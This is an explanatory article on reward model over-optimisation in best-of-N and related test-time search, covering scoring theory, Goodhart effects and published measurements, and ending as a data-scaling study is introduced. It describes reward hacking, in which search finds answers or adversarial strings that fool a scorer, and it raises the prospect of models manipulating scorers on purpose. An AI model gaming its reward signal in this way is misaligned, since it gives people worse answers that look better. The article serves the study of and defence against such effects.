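# Over-optimising a reward model during test-time search, and what the search costs

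## Scorers, sampling and search at answer time

Test-time search is a family of techniques for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. One model, the generator, produces several candidate answers to the same request. A second learned model, the scorer, scores each candidate, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This works because a model that answers badly on one attempt often answers well on another. But the scorer makes mistakes, and a search through enough candidates tends to find ones it overrates. Past some point, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

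### How a generator samples an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference near the start can produce a different answer. In a maths problem, one run might begin by factoring an expression and another by expanding it, and only one of these approaches may lead to a solution.

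A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the program draws each token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the top one, so repeated runs give the same answer. Search needs varied answers to choose from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 600 answers to each prompt at temperature 1.

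Most analyses, including *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), treat the samples as independent draws from one distribution. If a single draw is correct with probability p, the chance that N draws contain at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a generator that is right one time in ten, this chance is 34% with four draws and 81% with sixteen. The probability that a generator already gives to good answers is its coverage, which limits what search can achieve because no scorer can pick an answer that was never sampled. Even when the samples include a good answer, search still needs a way to identify it.

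### How people's comparisons become a score

For many tasks the scorer is a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI built one. The team showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 comparisons. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added a small output layer that produces a single number, and trained it so that the chosen summary would tend to get the higher number.

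The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. With a lead of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

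The formula uses only the difference between scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose to set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data.

Comparisons are attractive because labellers don't have to give absolute grades. But they are still judgements made under time pressure, and reasonable people can disagree about them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Comparisons are also fairly noisy training data. On a subset of the summarisation comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

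The reward models also misjudged some edited summaries. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. In another test, the researchers added the sentence "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the spoiled summary above the original in about two thirds of cases, and the larger model did so in about a quarter.

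Stiennon and colleagues expected such flaws because the reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8%.

### Scoring whole answers and scoring steps

A standard reward model rates finished answers. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) summarises, training usually applies the loss only to the model's output at the last token and discards its outputs at earlier tokens. When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers can train a scorer, often called a verifier, on those labels instead of on comparisons. These labels also depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a bad argument counts as a good example in the training data.

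A process reward model rates each step of an unfinished solution. One way to train it is to have people mark every step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, first trained a scorer on a public set of these labels and found it easy to exploit, even with a simple search. They suspected that the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, looked too different from those of their own generator, a version of Google's PaLM 2. So they produced labels automatically by having the generator finish each solution many times from every step, and used the results to estimate how likely it was to reach the right answer from there.

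Human labels record whether a step is valid, while automatic labels estimate how likely this particular generator is to reach a correct answer from that step. A valid step can therefore get a low estimate if the generator usually fails from there. To rank finished solutions, a developer also has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The minimum and the product are common choices, but Snell and colleagues got the best results from using the last step's score.

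### Best-of-N

The simplest search is best-of-N:

1. Draw N complete answers to the same prompt from the generator, each independently of the others.
2. Run the scorer on every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The search algorithm uses only the proxy reward, which is the score it maximises. The true reward is the quality that somebody actually wants, such as correctness or the considered preference of the person asking.

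Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the generator produces four answers. The true reward is a grade out of ten from a panel of textile conservators. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short: blot, rinse in cold water, use wool detergent, dry flat | 1.4 | 9 |
| Long and warmly written: the same advice, plus a useless step with white wine | 2.1 | 7 |
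| "Take it to a dry cleaner" | 0.3 | 4 |
| "Soak it in bleach", which destroys wool | −0.8 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns the long answer, which is only the second-best of the four but which the scorer ranked first because of its length and manner. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.7 over the short answer means that about two people in three are predicted to prefer it, which may be true of hurried labellers. The search still helped the user, because a single answer drawn at random would have earned a grade of 5 on average and had a one-in-four chance of ruining a jumper.

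### Searches that step in earlier

Best-of-N chooses among complete answers, while other methods intervene during generation. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) separates algorithms that choose single tokens from algorithms that work on partial or complete texts.

Beam search starts several solutions at once and scores their first steps with a process reward model. It keeps the best few, and the generator continues each of them in several ways before the next round of scoring. A search over 16 partial solutions might keep 4 per round and extend each in 4 ways.

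Token-by-token guidance uses a scorer to shift the generator's probabilities before each draw, making tokens that lead towards high-scoring answers more likely. Doing this exactly would require adding up the scores of every possible continuation, and Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Practical methods therefore use estimates.

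### Measuring how hard a search pulls

To compare weak and strong searches, researchers measure how far each one moves the output from what the generator would produce unaided. They usually use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the search returns it divided by the probability that the generator produces it in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the search returns. It is zero when the search changes nothing, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

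For best-of-N the standard value is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Line up all the answers that the generator could give, in order of score, and let u be the fraction that score below a particular answer. Best-of-N makes that answer about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before, because the other N − 1 draws all have to land below it. With N = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely and an answer in the middle becomes half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers yields log N from the first part and −(N − 1)/N from the second.

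KL divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach about 10 nats. The formula doesn't include the scorer's quality, so a scorer that gave random numbers would produce the same divergence as a perfect one. The divergence therefore measures how strongly the search selects, but doesn't show whether the selected answers are better. Comparing methods by KL divergence also needs care, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator against the scorer, uses far more of it than best-of-N for a similar gain.

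For several years papers quoted the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound with a different proof. The true value can be far below the bound. For example, a generator with two equally likely answers can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the search draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact for long answers, which matter most here, because the generator hardly ever produces the same text twice.

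### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues open their paper with Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model may rank ordinary answers quite well, but best-of-N makes its score the target and selects the answers with the highest scores, where the reward model's errors have the most effect.

Over-optimisation is the severe case, in which a stronger search raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues define it in nearly those terms and call it an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Not every scoring mistake is over-optimisation. When best-of-4 returned the second-best advice about the jumper, the scorer had overrated an answer, but we can only tell whether four samples were too many by comparing four with fewer. The table below makes that comparison, averaging over every way of drawing one, two,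 three or all four of the answers.

| Answers drawn | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 7.0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as more answers are drawn, while the true reward rises up to three answers and then falls. With three draws there is still a one-in-four chance that the long answer is not drawn and the short one wins, but with four draws there is no such chance. Khalaf and colleagues call the point past which the true reward falls, here three draws, the hacking threshold. They note that real cases need not have one, since the true reward may also rise throughout or fall from the first extra sample.

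Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in their summarisation project, where they used reinforcement learning to optimise generators to different degrees against an early reward model. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised summaries to the originals. With further optimisation their approval fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

Finding a turning point takes many measurements of true reward, and human judgement is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the true reward. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, searched against the smaller models and checked the winners with the gold model. This makes it practical to measure precise curves, but the gold model is itself learned, with any blind spots it picked up from people.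 On maths and programming tasks, researchers can often check correctness directly.

Someone running such a search on a real request can see the score go up but can't see the right-hand column of the table. Every candidate takes compute to generate and score, whether it improves the final answer or makes it worse. We therefore need to know when more search stops helping and how much compute it takes.

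## Why the highest-scoring answer can be a worse one

### The winner's curse

Suppose a generator produces sixteen answers of equal quality, and the scorer rates each one with a random error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. The scorer is unbiased on any single answer, but best-of-16 returns the answer with the highest error, so its score is on average 1.77 too high. With 1,000 answers, the average excess is 3.24.

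Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues explain it with an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated, so the winner pays too much. In best-of-N, the scores correspond to the bids.

The winner's curse makes the top score misleading, but it doesn't by itself make the choice bad. All sixteen answers were equally good, so the user lost only the compute. Whether picking the highest-scoring answer can lower quality depends on how the scorer's errors relate to real differences between answers.

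### Noise that only shrinks the gain

Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case with real differences. The score is the true reward X plus an error Z, and the error is independent of X, which means that good and bad answers attract the same mix of errors. Among answers with a score of s, the average true reward is then

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

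Here E is the average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula is exact when X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately correct when X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real quality. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better in quality, and the other 1.5 points come from error. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term Manheim and Garrabrant used in their 2018 classification of Goodhart effects.

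The table applies the formula to best-of-N when quality and error both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| N | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner | True reward with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The search raises the true reward by half as much as the score, and by less than it would with a perfect scorer, but the true reward keeps rising. If the errors had three times the standard deviation of the quality, the fraction would drop from a half to a tenth, and the gains would be small but still positive. This is because a higher score would still indicate a better answer on average, and a larger N would still produce higher-scoring winners. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the true reward did fall, so they conclude that either the errors had some other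 distribution or a different mechanism was at work.

The same reasoning extends to any scorer. Let m(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u, where u is again the fraction of the generator's answers that score lower. Weighting each rank by the factor N × u^(N−1) from the derivation of KL divergence gives

average true reward of best-of-N = ∫ m(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

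As N grows, this average depends on a smaller and smaller share of top-scoring answers. Half of all winners come from the highest-scoring 0.7% of answers when N = 100, and from the top 0.07% when N = 1,000. Extra samples always help if m(u) rises all the way to the top. But if the very highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, a large enough search will select them so often that the true reward falls.

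### Answers unlike the training data

One reason m(u) can fall near the top is that the reward model learned from ordinary answers, while the search selects unusual ones. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to explain most of the decline in their experiments. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn that longer is always better, even though extra words add nothing beyond some length. A single sample is rarely that long, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 might be.

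They also describe a causal version. Length may accompany quality in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length would yield long answers that are no more informative. This would shrink the gain, much as random noise does, but not necessarily reverse it.

The table shows the winning answers to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answers were generated by a model with 1.2 billion parameters and selected using a very small reward model with 12 million. The scores in the last column come from the gold reward model.

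| Samples drawn | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark about stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer within ten samples but no longer selected it at thirty. The gold model's score then recovers, but only because the gold model also makes a plain mistake and rates the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues caution that results for single questions are much less regular than averages over many questions.

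### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

For problems with a right answer, Yano and colleagues treat the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. If a single draw is correct with probability p, then N draws contain about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one.

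A second sample helps if the scorer does better than a coin flip at ranking ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two samples, the search returns a correct answer if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it scores higher. The chance of this is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p exactly when q is above one half.

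A large search depends on the extremes. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ lies near

μ + σ × √(2 log m)

The mean contributes a fixed amount however many draws there are, while the contribution of the standard deviation keeps growing. Past some number of samples, the group with the larger spread produces the highest score, even if its mean is lower. Combining the direction of the first step with the outcome for very large N gives four regimes. For normally distributed scores they look like this:

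| | Correct answers have the larger spread | Incorrect answers have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls throughout |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean has the advantage at every N. If the distributions are identical, the scores don't distinguish the groups, and accuracy stays at p.

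Over-optimisation belongs in the top right cell. The scorer prefers correct answers on average, but its scores for incorrect answers vary more, so a few of them get very high scores. Setting the two estimated maxima equal gives the point at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

where c marks correct answers and w marks wrong ones.

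### A worked example

Suppose correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. A random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one about 72% of the time. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, so the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.4²) = 3.125 and N* is e^3.125, or about 23.

If half of the generator's answers are correct, the exact accuracy of best-of-N, found by numerical integration, is as follows.

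| N | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 235 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at seven samples, well before 23. By 235 samples the whole gain has gone, and with 1,000 the user would do better to take the first answer. Yano and colleagues describe N* as a leading-order scale, meaning that its derivation keeps only the largest term, and don't present it as the exact optimum. The approximation is crude for small searches. Even for 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, it puts the average maximum at 3.72, when the true value is 3.24. The formula also leaves out p, which affects how many of the sampled answers are correct.

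The decline occurs because, beyond a certain point, answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct. The chance that an answer is correct is 64% at a score of 1, 70% at 2, 65% at 3, 48% at 4 and only 22% at 5. Incorrect answers are more likely than correct ones to score as high as 5, so a score of 5 is good evidence that an answer is wrong. The search doesn't account for this and returns the highest-scoring answer.

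The crossover is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. Keeping everything else in the example fixed and changing only the standard deviation of the incorrect scores gives:

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | Correct answer wins a single comparison | N* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 1.4 | 72% | about 23 |
| 1.8 | 69% | about 2 |

These three scorers would have nearly the same accuracy in a test on pairs of answers. Yet one would be safe in almost any practical search, while another would start to favour worse answers at very small N. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will behave when N is large.

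### Whether real scores have this pattern

Yano and colleagues checked the condition on a public collection of maths and programming answers, with 10,000 answers to each problem and 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models and reported the means and variances for three pairings of a maths benchmark with a generator. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all eighteen combinations of reward model and pairing, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in sixteen. When they looked at individual problems, they found both parts of the over-optimisation condition in about 71% of cases.

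The condition only implies that accuracy falls at some N, which may be too large to reach in practice, so it doesn't follow that 71% of real searches get worse. For the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, N* is about 22 based on the reported figures. For an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the weak generator Pythia-12B, the two spreads are so close that the formula gives an N* with hundreds of digits. Both calculations assume the summary figures are accurate and ignore differences between problems.

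Real scores aren't reliably normal either. For the smallest Skywork model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the correct-answer distributions and 23% of the incorrect-answer ones, while a skewed version of the curve did better on both. The general argument doesn't require normal scores, because Yano and colleagues base it on extreme value theory, which describes the maxima of large samples. For nearly any smooth distribution, suitably rescaled maxima approach one of three standard forms, and the group with the stronger upper tail supplies the highest score. The exponential formula for N* applies only to normal scores.

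The theory also shows that an imperfect scorer slows improvement even in favourable cases. A perfect selector's failure rate, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially as N grows. With an imperfect scorer, in the normal case with a favourable upper tail, the failure rate of best-of-N falls more slowly, roughly as a power of N. Each further reduction in errors then takes many more samples than coverage alone would imply.

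### When a few errors are enormous

The noise in the earlier formula was harmless partly because it was bell-shaped, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the paper's sense, if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Such distributions occasionally produce a value far larger than all the others. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary.

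Suppose a scorer works well, except that one answer in a thousand contains an odd string of characters that adds a random bonus, sometimes thousands of points, regardless of quality. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1% with ten samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. The scorer therefore usually improves the results of a small search, but a large search mostly returns whichever answer got the biggest bonus, which is no better on average than one picked at random.

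Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and they keep only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the definition above) and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a very light tail, as a normal error does, and the true reward has no upper bound, that average grows without limit instead. Best-of-N is a different procedure, but it also concentrates on the highest scores as N grows.

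Under these assumptions, the search can lose its whole gain, but it can't do worse than picking an answer at random. At any threshold, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to score above it, because the errors have the same distribution for both. In the worked example, accuracy could fall below the generator's average, from 50% to 37%, because the errors depended on quality and were more widely spread for incorrect answers. Errors of that kind are more dangerous, and they can do harm without heavy tails. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail doesn't harm best-of-N if it comes from the correct answers.

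Limiting the KL divergence doesn't protect against heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such scores, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero by making extremely high-scoring answers slightly less rare. Its true reward may not rise.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. The scores that Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model, gave to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on 30,000 strings of random tokens, although Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify. The researchers then used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's answers, and the chat model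 would almost never have produced it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. The researchers also acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. For these two models, heavy tails are a less convincing explanation of over-optimisation than errors that depend on the kind of answer.

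### How many turning points there can be

Anyone choosing N would like to know that the true reward has a single peak, because it would then be safe to stop at the first lasting decline. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect under the name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It covers any search with one adjustable strength, such as N, on three conditions:

1. A stronger search always shifts probability from lower-scoring answers towards higher-scoring ones. Formally, for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger search's probability density to the weaker one's increases with the score.
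2. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the search strength also increases with the score.
3. The true reward is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. Its density at rank u is N × u^(N−1), so the ratio of the density for a larger N to the density for a smaller N grows with u. The rate in the second condition is 1/N + log u, which also grows with u. The third condition is mild, since people usually grade on a finite scale and adding a constant removes negative values.

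Under the theorem, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. So despite its name, the theorem doesn't make a decline inevitable. In their analysis, the familiar rise and fall occurs when true reward increases with the score among the lowest-scoring answers and decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones. They built such a case from 60,000 answers by setting the proxy equal to the true reward except in the top few percent, where they reversed the relation. The true reward of best-of-N rose and then fell.

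As stated, though, the theorem is too broad. Suppose an answer is good (true reward 1) if its score lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th, and bad (true reward 0) otherwise. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer is then

0.6^N − 0.4^N + 0.99^N − 0.98^N

which is 21% for one sample, 22% for two, 9% for eight, 25% for seventy and under 1% for five hundred. This true reward satisfies every condition, yet it has two peaks with a valley between them. The proof relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that itself changes with N.

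For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if m(u), the average true reward at each rank, has at most one peak or one valley. The worked example meets this condition because the chance of being correct rises until a score of about 2 and then falls. Many real scorers may also meet it, but a scorer that makes different kinds of mistakes at different score levels may not. With such a scorer, someone who stops at the first decline could miss a later, higher peak, such as the one at seventy samples.

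Checking the shape requires true grades for the answers that large searches select. Once N passes about seventy, most selected answers are in the top 1% of scores, but a random sample of 100 graded answers has on average only one in that range.

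## Measurements of best-of-N past its best point

### A maths verifier that peaked at 400 samples

True grades are easiest to get for school maths, because every problem has a known answer and a program can check whatever a search returns. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used this to measure an early case of best-of-N getting worse. They created GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. They then trained a verifier in three steps:

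1. Fine-tune a language model on the training problems, to serve as the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark a solution correct if its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model on these solutions to predict the chance that a solution is correct.

Training of the generator stopped after two passes through the problems. With more passes, its single best guess kept improving, but its solutions became less varied and its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, fell.

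"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" reports an experiment that usually drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one a verifier scored highest. With six-billion-parameter models as both generator and verifier, this slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. When the verifier was kept fixed and the number of solutions varied, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall.

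Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" grows with the size of the search. Their training method makes this plausible. A particular wrong solution that appears once in a thousand draws has about a 10% chance of being among the 100 training solutions to a problem, but a 95% chance of appearing in a search over 3,000. The training data would therefore have contained few such solutions for the verifier to learn to reject.

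The verifier may also have relied on coarse cues instead of checking the working. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues take these results as a sign that verifiers often rely on such cues.

Letting the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer gave better results. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A wrong solution with a very high score can't win such a vote alone, because others near the top have to reach the same wrong number.

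### A gold model in place of people

Most requests have no answer key, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to score responses. It had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions.

In the main experiment, a generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

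Gold rewards in this experiment are measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with zero set at the generator's average score. A gold reward of 1.0 is therefore one standard deviation better than an average single answer. Running a separate search for every N would have been very wasteful, so the researchers drew one large pool of answers and, for each N, averaged over all the groups of N answers they could form from it. The earlier table about the wool jumper compared one, two, three and four answers in the same way.

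### The law and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward of best-of-N closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are numbers that they fitted to each curve.

The square root makes sense because the highest of N normally distributed scores grows roughly with √(log N). For large N, the KL divergence is close to log N, so the winning score grows roughly in proportion to d, which the αd term represents. The researchers interpret the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the share of the search that goes to selecting random noise. They attribute most of the βd² term to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

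The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. That gives:

- distance at the peak: d = α/(2β)
- KL divergence at the peak: α²/(4β²)
- gold reward at the peak: α²/(4β)

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but under the law it is the distance at which that score peaks.

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.16. These values are invented, but they give a curve of a realistic shape. The gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

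| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.98 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. About 50 samples reach 90% of the maximum, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. The gold reward would return to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion samples. With values like these, searching somewhat too hard wastes a lot of computation but loses little quality. This is true on average over many prompts, but results on a few prompts could be much worse.

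A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data after the fact, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether the law could predict new results. They chose its form using searches of up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) before running searches of up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and they report that it predicted the results well. They also saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a separate project in which a model answers questions using web pages.

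The proxy reward was harder to predict. It rose almost linearly with d, but curved enough that a linear fit extrapolated badly, and the researchers found no formula that worked well. A developer can't locate the peak from the proxy reward alone, and needs gold scores or other true grades to estimate α and β.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward than in plots against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

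### Changing the scorer, the data and the generator

Larger scorers did better. With the generator and the data fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the scorer's parameter count. β fell as the scorer grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gradual improvement in robustness. They left out two scorers with fewer than 3 million parameters because these had learned almost nothing and didn't fit the trend.

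A small change in β can move the turning point a long way. In the invented example, cutting β by a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12, raises the peak gold reward from 1.0 to 1.33. It also moves the peak from 1,400 samples to about 180,000, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A turning point measured for one scorer is therefore a poor guide to another's.

More data also helped, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with scorer size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers checked whether such a scorer needed longer training. A scorer that guesses has an average training penalty of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 on held-out data, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same amount of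 training as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655 and gave clearly better gold scores. Larger scorers didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold, but the researchers say that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be specific to the setup.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data do about equally well in a search over 1,000 samples, regardless of their size and training data. This partly conflicts with the earlier calculation, in which reward models with nearly equal accuracy on pairs had very different turning points. Both results could hold if reward models from one family, trained in the same way, tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. In that case, the finding gives little reassurance about comparing reward models from different developers.

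Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter scorer. The larger generator gave better answers to begin with and gained less from the search. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which for best-of-N means almost the same number of samples, so the larger generator did not find the scorer's weaknesses sooner, as one might expect. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the law may not hold for models that are.

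### How the peak grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, which the earlier experiments had left open. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their scorers are Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the generator is a Qwen chat model with 4 billion.

They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding, and paired up the 600 answers to each prompt, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained scorers on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. To test each scorer, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N they tried.

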